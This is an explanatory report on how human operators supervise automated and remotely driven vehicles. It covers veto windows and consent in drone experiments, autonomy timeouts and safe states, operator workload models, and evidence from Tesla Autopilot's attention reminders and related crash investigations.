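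Eight mistakes among 12 people are too few to support a strong conclusion. The *p*-value of 0.878 means that differences this large would be unremarkable if the version had no effect. Manual users made the most mistakes, and they had to arm and fire the weapons themselves, so over-trust in automatic firing can't explain theirs. The researchers think that these participants had settled into a fixed routine of scanning the screens, or had too little time between the cancellation and the attack. Too little time could equally explain the super-active users' mistakes. The abstract of the 2005 report mentions the mistakes under management by exception but leaves out that manual users made more.

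Super-active users also caught most of the cancelled attacks. The three people with this version correctly stopped an arming or firing 13 times, out of a nominal 15 cancelled attacks (five each over the two sessions). The actual number depended on how they had flown the mission. Automation bias may have caused the failures, but the results would look much the same if these participants had just been busy.

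### Two experiments that did test consent

Ruff and colleagues (2002) compared manual control, consent and exception with one, two and four simulated drones. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the results, consent gave the best performance and situation awareness, though not always the lowest workload. Manual control got sharply worse as the number of drones grew.

In a 2004 experiment, according to the MIT team's summary, Ruff and colleagues no longer found a significant difference between consent and exception in performance or workload. Participants working under exception tended to carry out the recommended action themselves before the software could, so in practice they treated the veto window as a request for approval. In a follow-up with four drones, shorter windows raised workload and worsened performance, and participants still did not wait for the computer to act. They may not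 have trusted it, or they may have been agreeing without really evaluating the recommendation.

*Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger experiment that tested the same people at four levels of autonomy. It analysed data from 41 participants, who each flew four five-minute missions with four simulated drones. The drones photographed soldiers along several routes, and each photograph had to be labelled friendly, neutral or enemy. At the end, the participant chose a route without enemies for a convoy.

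In the manual condition, participants labelled every photograph, and in the advice condition, the drone suggested a label. In the consent condition, the drone filled in the label and the participant had to confirm or change it. In the veto condition, the drone filled in and confirmed the label, and the participant could change it afterwards. Despite its name, this condition gave participants no time to veto a label before it was confirmed. The software acted and then informed the participant, which is level 7 on the scale.

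| Condition | Targets correctly identified | Workload (NASA-TLX) | Participants who chose a wrong route, out of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 84.3% | 61.2 | 4 |
| Advice | 85.0% | 60.8 | 0 |
| Consent | 89.1% | 54.0 | 1 |
| Veto | 88.5% | 52.6 | 2 |

Participants identified targets significantly better and had significantly lower workload in the consent and veto conditions than in the manual and advice conditions. Consent and veto did not differ significantly from each other. The researchers also planted errors in each mission. The drones flew past two targets without photographing them and, in every condition except manual, mislabelled two others. In the veto condition, participants left the most wrong labels uncorrected and found fewer of the missed targets than when they did all the labelling themselves. Rebensky and colleagues report no significance test for these differences.

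The researchers suggest that participants in the veto condition had become over-trusting and complacent. But reported trust did not differ significantly between conditions. The researchers also counted photographs that participants took by hand as a sign of distrust, and the difference was still not significant when they tested these together with the trust ratings (*p* = 0.06). They had excluded six people with extreme scores on these two measures, which may have removed noise or hidden a real effect.

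The screen layout could explain why participants checked the drones less in the veto condition, even if they trusted the drones equally in both conditions. In the consent condition, each photograph stayed on a list marked "urgent" until the participant dealt with it. In the veto condition, it went straight to a list marked "solved". About 24 photographs arrived in five minutes, or roughly one every 12 seconds, and someone that busy has little reason to open a list of solved problems.

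### Why the results differ

The MIT result contradicts Ruff and colleagues' first experiment less directly than it seems to. Cummings and Mitchell treat their active version as the closest equivalent of management by consent, and note that it performed worst, whereas Ruff and colleagues' consent condition had performed best. But the active version only gave advice about the schedule. Its users still had to arm and fire every weapon themselves, while a consent system would have needed one button press.

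The tasks also differed in how valuable it was to act first. At MIT, an attack had to happen within a 20-second slot, so software that acted on time gained points that a slow human would lose. In the study by Rebensky and colleagues, participants could correct a label after the drone had confirmed it, so acting first mattered less.

The software also went wrong in different ways. The MIT software followed its plan exactly and made a mistake only when the plan was out of date, and each time a red message and a sound warned the participant. Ruff and colleagues' decision aid was right 95 per cent of the time. In the 2022 experiment the drones' labels were right about 92 per cent of the time. Nothing marked the wrong ones, so participants who had stopped looking at the photographs would miss them. This could explain why the harm from passive supervision is easier to see in that experiment than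 in the MIT one, but so could the difference in sample size.

### Whether a veto window keeps a person in control

A person who can stop a machine may still not be in control of it. To stop a wrong attack in the MIT simulation, a participant had to notice that the target had been cancelled, work out which drone was heading for it, and stop that drone before the countdown ended. The countdown box showed a target, an action and a time, none of which would reveal the mistake to someone who had missed the cancellation.

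Thirty seconds also leaves the operator little time. Suppose an operator looks at the box 10 seconds after it appears, takes 8 seconds to check the target against the latest orders and 3 seconds to stop the attack. These invented times add up to 21 seconds, which leaves 9 to spare. If two drones need stopping at once, the second takes another 11 seconds, and the operator is 2 seconds too late. The extra 12.1 seconds people needed in the air traffic experiment would use 40 per cent of the window, although the tasks are very different.

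In the MIT study, super-active users stopped 13 attacks but used the box for only five of them. They stopped the other eight by deleting the target from the drone's plan, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues see this as a sign that participants understood the situation well. It also suggests that much of their control came from keeping up with orders, since an operator can delete a target as soon as the cancellation arrives, before there is anything to veto.

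Overloaded operators are the hardest case. In the busier sessions, some participants coped by ignoring one or more drones, and one left a drone circling for over seven minutes. Ignoring drones was a sensible way to save the rest of the mission and worked better than trying to manage all four. But a 30-second veto window can open and close many times in seven minutes, and the drone would act each time. With an autonomy timeout, the drone would have stopped acting until the operator returned to it.

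Mitchell and colleagues give a real example in which the power to veto did not help. During the war in Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Mitchell and colleagues say that the Army often ran Patriot in modes corresponding to level 6, and that its operators did not recognise that the system had locked on to aircraft instead of enemy missiles, so they did not know they had a reason to object.

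Cummings and Mitchell conclude that management by exception may be unacceptable for releasing weapons but more suitable for reconnaissance, where a wrong action does less harm. The 2022 experiment shows why the two uses are hard to separate. Its drones only took and labelled photographs, but participants used the labels to decide where to send the convoy, and in the veto condition two of the 41 chose a route with enemies on it.

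## Autonomy that expires unless the operator renews it

Unlike a veto window, an autonomy timeout requires the operator to act to keep the vehicle going. This greatly reduces the harm an operator can cause by falling asleep, but it also gives attentive operators a steady stream of extra work. If the work becomes too much, they can avoid most of it by renewing permission without looking at the vehicle, and the timeout then gives little protection.

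### How a timeout works

Suppose a delivery robot has a 30-second limit:

1. The operator looks at the robot's camera picture and permits it to continue.
2. A clock on the robot starts to count down from 30 seconds.
3. A few seconds before the end, the operator's console gives a warning.
4. If the operator renews the permission, the clock starts again from 30 seconds.
5. If not, the robot stops, and it moves again only when the operator gives new permission.

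The designer has to decide what counts as a renewal. Pressing a button is quick but shows only that somebody pressed it. Answering a question about the camera picture would be better evidence that the operator had looked, though it would take longer. A steering command could also count, since an operator who has just steered the robot round a parked van has presumably seen the van.

If every renewal resets the clock to 30 seconds, an operator who renews ten seconds early loses those ten seconds and effectively has a 20-second limit. The system could instead add 30 seconds to the time left, but an operator could then press the button ten times and leave for five minutes.

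Even a 30-second limit does not help with sudden failures, since a car at 35 miles per hour covers about 470 metres in that time. Timeouts suit problems that build up slowly, such as a navigation error that takes a robot further off its route every minute.

### Safe states on the ground and in the air

A ground vehicle can usually stop and easily stay where it is, but whether that is safe depends on the place. A car that stops on a level crossing could kill someone, while a robot on a pavement is a nuisance. It is better for the car to pull over first, if it can find a suitable place and drive there without help.

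An aircraft has no equally simple option. A multirotor drone can hover and a fixed-wing drone can circle, but doing so uses energy. Suppose a drone has 15 minutes of battery left, needs 5 minutes to fly home and must land with 2 minutes in reserve. It can hold for at most 8 minutes before it has to leave, whether or not the operator has come back.

| Safe state | What it requires | What can go wrong |
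|---|---|---|
| Stop at once (ground) | Working brakes | The vehicle blocks traffic, or another vehicle hits it |
| Pull over and stop (ground) | Enough autonomy to find a place and reach it | There is no safe place nearby |
| Hover or circle (air) | Energy, and a reliable position | The battery or fuel runs low, or the wind is too strong |
| Return to base (air) | Energy and a clear path | The route crosses an obstacle or a dangerous area |
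| Land at once (air) | Clear ground below | There are people, traffic or water underneath |

The MIT drone simulation described in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) had an emergency return-to-base button. It deleted the rest of the drone's mission and planned a straight line home, which could pass through an area that enemy weapons covered. Cummings and Mitchell also note that designers can give most vehicles a contingency plan for when nobody attends to them, but that the mission is likely to suffer if the waits for an operator grow unexpectedly. Waiting can be extremely hazardous for an underwater vehicle that has to surface to communicate.

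### Rules for remotely driven cars

The Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), a German transport ministry regulation on remotely driven cars, defines a "minimal-risk state" as a standstill with the hazard lights on. The car must stop in as safe a place as possible, with due regard for the traffic and for the people in and around it. Either the remote driver or the car can start the manoeuvre. The definition does not specify what should prompt the car to do so, but its wording could cover a lost link, a technical fault or a remote driver who has stopped responding.

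A remotely driven car may have to reach this state after losing its driver. A sentence in the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's earlier draft, the *Road Traffic Remote Control Regulation* (2024), would have let the equipment bring the car to a safe stop with driving functions less capable than German law requires of an automated car. The final definition leaves that sentence out.

Under the regulation, a remote driver is legally the car's driver whenever they are controlling it or ought to be, so looking away does not end their responsibility. Their training must cover delays in the data link, taking and returning control, and how workload and situation awareness affect safety. Each vehicle's keeper must also have independent researchers study how remote driving affects traffic and the remote drivers.

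Germany's remote-driving rules took effect on 1 December 2025 and run for five years, according to *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*, a summary by the law firm CMS. heise online's *Federal government creates legal basis for the use of remote-controlled cars* (2025) explains that they allow remote driving on German public roads for the first time. Keepers have to submit interim reports every year, but the researchers' final report is due 36 months after a vehicle's registration, so the first final reports are unlikely before December 2028.

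Switzerland has concentrated on vehicles that drive themselves. Scherwey's *Sicherer Betrieb fahrerloser automatisierter Fahrzeuge* (2026) describes an ordinance that has allowed driverless vehicles on defined routes since 1 March 2025. The British standards body, BSI, has published guidance on the operator in *Human factors for remote operations of vehicles* and on the safe stop in *Minimal risk events (MRX) for automated vehicles* (2025).

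### A lost link and an inattentive operator

A vehicle can detect a lost link by checking for signals that the console sends automatically, perhaps several times a second. If none arrives for a second or two, the vehicle goes into its safe state. The time limit can be very short because these signals take none of the operator's time, but they also keep arriving if the operator falls asleep.

A timeout for inattention needs a signal that only the operator can give. Giving each signal takes some of the operator's time, so the limit has to be longer than for a lost link. If the clock runs on the vehicle, this timeout will eventually catch a lost link too, because the renewals will stop arriving. With a 30-second limit, though, the vehicle might travel for most of that time with nobody able to intervene, so it also needs a separate safeguard against a lost link.

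A clock on the console can stop the vehicle only by sending it a command, which won't arrive if the link has failed. A clock on the vehicle can stop it without the link, but the designer has to allow for delays in receiving renewals. Some driverless-car companies reported one-way delays of 300 milliseconds or more, so a renewal sent in the last fraction of a second before the clock runs out could arrive too late.

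The best safe state may also differ between an inattentive operator and a lost link. An inattentive operator may respond to a warning within seconds, so the drone might sensibly circle nearby. A drone that has lost its link could circle until its battery ran low without regaining contact, so flying back towards its base may be better.

### A design that tracks the operator's eyes

An attentive operator would not need to keep renewing permission if the console could detect lapses in attention. Perry and Kresevic (2022), in the Boeing patent *Method and System for Detecting and Remedying Situation Awareness Failures in Operators*, propose detecting them with an eye-tracking camera beside the screen. The patent includes no test results, so it is not evidence that the method works.

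The camera detects which reading on the screen the operator is looking at, such as airspeed, altitude or battery power. The system stores the value the operator last saw and keeps comparing it with the current value. If the two differ by more than a set amount, the system treats the operator as unaware of the change, gives an alert and starts a timer. If the operator does not become aware of the change before the timer expires, the console orders the vehicle to circle where it is or to fly a planned route to a chosen point.

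For example, suppose an operator last looked at a drone's airspeed when it was 60 knots, and it is now 72. If the threshold is 10 knots, the alert sounds and the timer starts. When the operator looks at the reading, the stored value becomes 72 and the timer stops. The patent also allows a second threshold, such as 15 knots, beyond which the system skips the warning and puts the drone into its fail-safe mode. A designer could require two readings to be out of date before the system reacts.

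This has a clear advantage over a button, because the operator has to look at the right part of the screen. It also adds no work while the operator is keeping up. However, an operator can look at a number without taking it in, and one glance in response to the alert would be enough to stop the timer.

The method also works only if the reading changes. If an airspeed sensor sticks at 60 knots, the stored and current values match no matter how long ago the operator looked. Live video is harder still, because a person walking into the picture doesn't change any number on the screen. In gusty air, the airspeed may keep crossing the threshold and set off repeated alerts. Parasuraman and Riley named false alarms as a common reason people give up on automation.

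The fail-safe command comes from the console, so the design would also need a separate safeguard against a lost link.

### How many vehicles one person can keep going

Every renewal takes time, which limits how many vehicles an operator can supervise. The usual estimate uses two averages: neglect time, and interaction time, which Crandall, Cummings and Nehme (2009), in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, define as the average time the operator must spend with a vehicle to restore or maintain its performance. Writing *NT* for neglect time and *IT* for interaction time, the most vehicles one person can handle is:

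Number of vehicles = *NT*/*IT* + 1

Suppose a robot needs 6 seconds of attention and can then manage alone for 24. In those 24 seconds the operator has time to give four other robots 6 seconds each, which makes five robots in all.

A timeout limits neglect time. If each check takes 6 seconds, then by the formula one person could supervise 101 robots that can each run safely alone for ten minutes. A 30-second limit reduces that number to five. Making the robots more reliable would not raise it unless somebody also lengthened the limit.

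Five robots are also too many in practice, because they leave the operator no spare time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. With a check every 30 seconds, three robots occupy 60 per cent of the operator's time and four occupy 80 per cent.

The formula further assumes that the operator turns to each vehicle the moment it needs attention. In reality, a vehicle may have to wait while the operator finishes with another one, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add the waiting time, *WT*, to the interaction time:

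Number of vehicles = *NT*/(*IT* + *WT*) + 1

If each robot in the example waits 6 seconds on average, the limit falls from five to three.

Using data from the busier sessions of the MIT experiment, Cummings and Mitchell found that including the waits lowered the estimated maximum number of vehicles a person could control by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the version of the schedule panel. The drop was smallest for the super-active version, which had the veto window. By this estimate, participants with the active version could not properly control even the four drones they had. Each version had only three participants, so the percentages are rough. The paper also presents the formula's result as an upper limit rather than a prediction.

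On average, drones waited 264 seconds because participants had not noticed that the drones needed attention, 82 seconds while participants worked on the drones' problems, and 35 seconds in a queue behind another drone. These figures appear to be totals for a 30-minute session. The software counted a participant as unaware whenever a drone needed attention and the participant was doing nothing else, so it would have included someone who had seen the problem and was still thinking about it.

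A timeout could shorten some of these waits and lengthen others. The warning before a permission expires would prompt an idle operator who has overlooked a drone. But the extra checks take time, so drones with real problems would spend longer in the queue.

#### Why the averages are not enough

Crandall and colleagues argue that neglect time and interaction time are useful but too coarse to describe how a vehicle behaves. Their model uses the probability that the vehicle is in each possible condition at each moment since the operator last attended to it. These probabilities matter when choosing a time limit. For example, two robots could both have an average neglect time of two minutes. If one always needs help after exactly two minutes, a one-minute limit brings the operator back in time. If the other runs into trouble at random, it has about a 39 per cent chance of doing so within a minute,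 so the same limit will often be too late.

The model also includes how long an operator takes to choose the next vehicle to deal with, and how the operator sets priorities. People do not always make these choices well. In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011), 16 people supervised teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots. Participants had eight minutes to collect 22 objects from a maze-like building. Their score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still inside at the end.

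Scores were highest with four to six robots, and participants lost more robots as the team grew. Those with eight could have left two idle, but only three people used fewer robots than they had. On average, participants sent more than six into the building in the first minute. In the last minute, many had to order out robots that had not yet collected anything. It would therefore be risky to give operators as many vehicles as they like and expect them to set some aside when they can't keep up with the renewals.

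Stopping would also have been the wrong safe state in this task, because a robot that halted inside the building when its permission expired would have counted as lost unless the participant got it moving again in time.

The researchers then used a model to calculate which robot the operator should attend to. They concluded that operators should treat the results as guidance rather than orders, because small changes in the situation can make the model wrong. A fixed timeout also determines where the operator's attention goes, but more crudely, because the vehicle closest to timing out comes next even if another is in more trouble.

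### When a shorter limit is less safe

Checking a vehicle every 30 seconds is safer than checking it every 60 if the operator really looks each time. If four vehicles each need a 6-second check, a 30-second limit takes up 80 per cent of the operator's time (24 seconds out of every 30), while a 60-second limit takes up 40 per cent.

When renewals take 80 per cent of the operator's time, 6 seconds in every 30 are left for everything else. If one vehicle needs 90 seconds of work, the other three will need nine renewals in that time. The operator can interrupt the work nine times, let properly functioning vehicles stop, or renew their permission without checking them.

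To see what the last choice does, let *T* be the time between renewals and *q* the share of renewals that the operator makes without looking. As in the earlier model of checking, the next renewal is *T*/2 away on average when a fault starts. With probability *q*, the operator renews without looking and the fault goes unseen for another *T*. With probability *q*², the same thing happens twice in a row, and so on. The average number of extra intervals is *q* + *q*² + *q*³ + …, which equals *q*/(1 − *q*). The average delay before the operator sees the fault is then:

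Mean delay = *T*/2 + *Tq*/(1 − *q*)

The table applies this to the four vehicles. It assumes that a renewal without looking takes one second.

| Time limit | Renewals made without looking | Operator's time occupied | Average delay before the operator sees a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | None | 80% | 15 seconds |
| 30 seconds | Half | 47% | 45 seconds |
| 60 seconds | None | 40% | 30 seconds |
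| 60 seconds | One in ten | 37% | 37 seconds |

An operator who skips half the checks under the 30-second limit takes longer to see a fault than one who skips a tenth of them under the 60-second limit. In this comparison, the shorter limit leads to faster detection only if the operator renews without looking less than about 42 per cent of the time. Skipping checks also reduces the workload from 80 to 47 per cent, which gives the operator a reason to do it. Researchers who measured only workload might conclude that the operator was coping well.

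These numbers are invented, and the argument depends on operators skipping more checks when the limit is shorter, which seems likely when they are overloaded. But an operator with a single vehicle would spend only 20 per cent of the time on checks under the 30-second limit, and might look before every renewal. Boredom could still lead to careless renewals, and the attention timers in Tesla cars provide some field evidence on whether people answer such prompts by reflex.

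The formula also assumes that each renewal is independent of the last, and that an operator who looks always sees the fault. Real lapses probably come in runs, because an operator who is too tired to look now will probably still be tired in 30 seconds. Runs make the delay longer. In the extreme case, where one operator looks every time and a colleague never does, the two skip half the checks between them, but the colleague never sees a fault.

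The timeout works well against an absent operator, but much less well against one who keeps pressing the button while thinking about something else.

A limit can be too short even when the operator looks every time. In the earlier example of how often to check, the best interval was two minutes, with a total loss of 1 unit per minute. A 30-second limit would raise that to about 2.1 units, almost all of it attention taken from other work. A designer could reduce this by varying the limit with the risk, for instance by giving a delivery robot several minutes on an empty path and 30 seconds near a school.

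### Testing the remedies together

A search found no study that tested short timeouts, voice coordination and visible timers together on remotely piloted vehicles. The nearest match was *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, which tested a screen for people who monitor automated vehicles. The screen showed how long a vehicle had been standing still and gave a visual alert after 10 seconds. The experiment did not test permission that expires or operators talking to each other.

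Evidence about each remedy alone may be a poor guide to how they would work together. In the example with four vehicles and a 30-second limit, the operator has only 6 seconds to spare in each cycle, so a ten-second conversation with a colleague would mean a late renewal or a skipped check. With a 60-second limit, the operator would have 36 seconds to spare, easily enough for the same conversation. A visible countdown might help the operator decide which vehicle to look at next, or it might lead the operator to focus on resetting the timers instead of checking the vehicles.

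Testing every combination of timeouts, voice coordination and timers, each present or absent, would take eight versions of the system. The researchers would have to plant faults and record how long operators took to find them. They would also need to track operators' eyes, because a log of button presses cannot show whether an operator checked before renewing.

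## Attention timers in Tesla cars

Autopilot, the Tesla system that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, includes an autonomy timeout. The driver has to keep showing signs of attention, and the car slows to a stop if they ignore its warnings for long enough. About two million American cars have some version of the system, so there is evidence of how people treat a timeout on ordinary journeys. Unlike a remote operator, a Tesla driver sits in the car, supervises one vehicle and risks injury if it crashes.

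### From reminder to lockout

The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) describes how the timeout worked in early 2018. The car used a sensor to detect slight turning force, or torque, on the steering wheel as a sign that the driver's hands were on it. If the sensor detected no torque for a set period, the car began a series of warnings. The period depended on the speed, the road and the traffic. It was three minutes when the car was following another vehicle on a divided highway at more than 45 miles per hour.

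| Time without detected torque | What the car did | Distance covered at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 3 min | Flashed a light and displayed a message | 3.3 miles |
| 3 min 15 s | Sounded a first warning | 3.5 miles |
| 3 min 25 s | Sounded a second warning | 3.7 miles |
| 3 min 30 s | Sounded a continuous chime, turned on the hazard lights and slowed to a stop in its lane | 3.8 miles |

Using the turn signal or a button on the steering wheel also reset the timer. A driver who received three audible warnings within an hour could not use Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, until they switched the car off and on again.

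This lockout adds a penalty to the timeout. Inattentive drivers lose the convenience of the system for the rest of the journey, whereas they could otherwise turn it back on at once and lose little. This gives them a good reason to respond before the last stage, but not to avoid the first.

Torque on the steering wheel is weak evidence of attention. A driver may hold the wheel too still for the sensor to register, or nudge it with a knee while reading a message. A camera pointed at the driver's face gives better evidence, because it can detect when the driver looks away from the road. But Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Finding windows of opportunity* that no technology on the market can determine what a driver is thinking.

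### The Mountain View crash

On 23 March 2018, a 38-year-old software engineer was driving to work in a Tesla Model X, with Autopilot on, along US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California. At one junction, a widening triangle of pavement separates the through lanes from a left-hand exit. Autopilot steered into the triangle 5.9 seconds before the crash. Two seconds later it no longer detected a car ahead and began to accelerate from 62 miles per hour towards the 75 that the driver had set. The car hit a crash cushion at the end of a concrete barrier at 71 miles per hour. The driver did not brake or steer away, and he died in hospital.

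Autopilot had been on continuously for almost 19 minutes. During that time the car gave two visual warnings about the driver's hands, one of which progressed to an audible warning. Over the whole trip, the car detected no torque for more than seven minutes, or 34.4 per cent of the time Autopilot was on.

His last hands-off period began only about six seconds before the impact, too late for the three-minute timer, or even a 15-second one, to warn him. The NTSB nevertheless criticises the timing of the warnings as insufficient to prompt a response that would have prevented the crash. More frequent warnings earlier in the drive might have made it harder for him to become absorbed in something else, but they could not have helped him much in the last six seconds.

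He was probably playing a game on his phone. The phone's logs showed that a strategy game was the frontmost application when the car crashed. In the preceding 11.5 minutes the phone had used an average of 204 kilobytes a minute, compared with less than 1 kilobyte a minute overnight, which is consistent with online play. The logs could not show whether he was holding the phone. But the car had detected torque for about two-thirds of the time on Autopilot, so he may well have satisfied the sensor for part of the time he was playing.

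He also knew about the fault. Four days earlier he had texted a friend that Autopilot had almost made him hit the median again at that junction. The car's logs for 27 February and 19 March show Autopilot steering left at what appeared to be the same place. Both times the car had detected his hands on the wheel, and he steered back within two seconds.

His over-trust is hard to describe as a mistaken belief about Autopilot's reliability, because he had good reason to distrust it at one particular spot and relied on it there anyway. He would have learned nothing new from a warning in the owner's manual.

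The NTSB attributed the crash to Autopilot's steering and to the driver's failure to respond because of distraction and overreliance on the system. It found that the car could not effectively monitor his engagement and that steering torque was an ineffective measure of it. It also found that he would most likely have survived if the authorities had repaired the crash cushion, which another car had wrecked 11 days earlier.

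### What drivers learned in a month

Mueller and colleagues, at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied how drivers' responses to the reminders change with practice. They followed 14 people, 12 of them men, who had never used such a system. Each received 90 minutes of training, then drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month while cameras recorded the driver and the road.

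The reminders in these cars still depended on steering torque. They began with a silent message and a flashing light on the central screen, which lasted up to about 15 seconds. The car then sounded one tone, then two, then a continuous tone. At that point the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autosteer for the rest of the trip.

Participants drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders, or about one every three miles. They responded to 98 per cent of them during the silent stage. Another 72 escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout. One driver accounted for 12 of the lockouts.

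| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that ended in the silent stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Average length of a silent reminder | 3.45 s | 3.08 s |
| Time to put a hand back on the wheel | 2.77 s | 2.81 s |
| Reminders that began with a hand already on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

Drivers learned to respond before the reminders became unpleasant. Escalations per 1,000 miles fell by 64 per cent, while silent reminders rose by 26 per cent. Both changes were statistically significant. The fall in lockouts is less informative because one person accounted for many of them.

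The researchers conclude that drivers learned to respond faster, but their measurements only partly support this. Silent reminders became about 0.4 seconds shorter, but drivers whose hands were off the wheel took as long to put one back in the fourth week as in the first. They did let go again 1.1 seconds sooner after a reminder ended.

Drivers paid less attention to driving over the same weeks, at least around the reminders. The researchers examined the video from ten seconds before to ten seconds after each reminder. For reminders that ended in the silent stage, the share of that time drivers spent with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first and fourth weeks. The share spent looking down or over the shoulder rose by 9 points, as did the share spent on activities unrelated to driving, such as using a phone.

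Drivers learning to avoid false alarms could explain part of this, but is unlikely to explain all of it. About half of the silent reminders began while the driver had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough to register. If drivers learned to avoid these, the remaining reminders would mostly involve people with their hands off, even if nobody was letting go more often. However, multiplying the weekly rate of silent reminders by the share that began with no hands on the wheel gives about 52 per 1,000 miles in week 1 (262 × 0.20) and 189 in week 4 (331 × 0.57), a large increase even though the calculation is rough because the researchers could not see the driver's hands in every video.

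The reminders also took drivers' eyes off the road. Drivers looked at the road for 77 per cent of the ten seconds before a silent reminder and 56 per cent of the time while it was on. They spent most of the difference looking at the central screen, where the message was. Afterwards, they looked at the road only about as much as they had before the reminder.

Drivers could end a reminder without looking at the road. They nudged the steering wheel by hand in 63 per cent of cases and with another part of the body, such as a knee, in 3 per cent. In 14 per cent they turned a scroll wheel on the steering wheel. If remote operators renewed permission by reflex like this, they would take longer to notice a fault.

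Some drivers may not have understood how to respond to the car's reminders. Nine of the 16 lockouts had usable video of the driver's hands, and in eight of those the driver already had a hand on the wheel when the first reminder began. These drivers may have thought that they were complying and that the warning was wrong.

The study had no comparison group driving without reminders, so it can't show whether people would have been less attentive without them. Mueller and colleagues also looked only at the periods around reminders, not whole trips. Still, a designer who counted only escalations and lockouts would have seen a large improvement in the same month that drivers were letting go of the wheel more.

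### The recall and the regulator's review

In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars because Autopilot's controls might be insufficient to prevent misuse. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse had apparently played a part. Tesla fixed the recalled cars with a software update. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, the update made the visual warnings more prominent, added checks and let the car suspend Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to stay engaged.

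NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) explains why the regulator opened a review of the remedy four months later. The agency listed 20 crashes and had concerns about the results of its own preliminary tests of updated cars. Part of the remedy was also optional and easy for drivers to reverse.

Twenty crashes among two million cars cannot show whether the update made driving safer, since nobody knows how many there would have been without it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) quotes the regulator on a more informative test, which found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update if something obscured the cabin camera. Covering the camera may therefore have been enough to bring back the old timing.

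By January 2026 Tesla had updated 98.8 per cent of the recalled cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure doesn't measure how well the update works. A search found no announcement that NHTSA has closed its review.

The regulator's newer investigations concern Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that also requires constant supervision. In March 2026 the regulator escalated an investigation into whether the system, fitted to 3.2 million cars, fails to warn drivers when visibility is poor. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi cited 43 videos in a letter. The videos, which drivers had posted, appeared to show people asleep in moving Teslas, and 17 were from 2026. They don't show how common this is, but they suggest that the safeguards can fail when a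 driver falls asleep, which is the kind of lapse a timeout ought to handle best.

On 13 October 2026, a Tesla entered a closed stretch of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. Digital Trends notes that investigators have not independently confirmed that the system was active.

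SlashGear's *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* reports a claim by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that a recent version of Full Self-Driving "nags" drivers less. Fewer reminders could mean fewer false alarms or longer lapses of attention without a warning.

### Camera monitoring

Tesla has relied mainly on the cabin camera to monitor drivers since 2024, according to Digital Trends. The owner's manual says that the monitoring does not work if something covers the camera, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. In July 2026, someone filmed a driver in large sunglasses who appeared to be asleep at about 100 kilometres per hour in British Columbia, with two children in the car.

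Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, so it monitors their attention with a camera rather than through torque on the wheel. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, published in March 2026, covers two crashes, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which Ford cars using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. The NTSB found the monitoring ineffective at detecting distraction or disengagement. According to the Reuters journalist Shepardson, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the crashes would still have occurred with Ford's updated version.

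The NTSB also listed alcohol-impaired driving among the safety issues, so poor monitoring was not the only problem. Ford, quoted by Collision Repair Mag, said that investigators had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. Monitoring can still be poor without such faults, since a camera can work as designed and miss a distracted driver if the design is too lenient. Two fatal crashes also can't show how many lapses the cameras caught on other journeys.

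Other manufacturers' systems have these weaknesses too. The Insurance Institute tested the safeguards in 14 partially automated systems and rated only one acceptable (Krisher, 2024, *Tesla rated ‘poor’ in automated driving safety test*). The NTSB's vice chair said that the US government has no clear safety standards for such systems, so they can differ greatly between manufacturers (Fortune, 2026). Homendy also warned against judging Tesla's system to be worse because of the number of crashes Tesla reports, since the company is much better at reporting them.

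### What transfers to remote operation

All of these people were driving, so applying the evidence to remote operators requires inference. The finding most likely to carry over is that people learn the timing, since a fixed interval is as easy to learn at a console as in a car. Pressing a button also takes even less effort than nudging a wheel.

Learning the interval between reminders would not always be harmful. Although a driver who uses that time to read messages is misusing the car, checking another vehicle is part of a remote operator's job, and knowing when each permission expires would help the operator plan.

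An operator supervising several vehicles would also get many more prompts. At 60 miles per hour, a reminder every 3.15 miles comes about every three minutes. With five cars at the same rate, the operator would get one every 38 seconds, and so would get plenty of practice at responding without looking.

Cameras might work better in a control room than in a car, because the lighting is steady and nobody needs sunglasses. However, the measurement would be harder, because the camera would have to detect which vehicle's picture the operator is looking at, while in a car it is often enough to detect whether the driver is facing the road.

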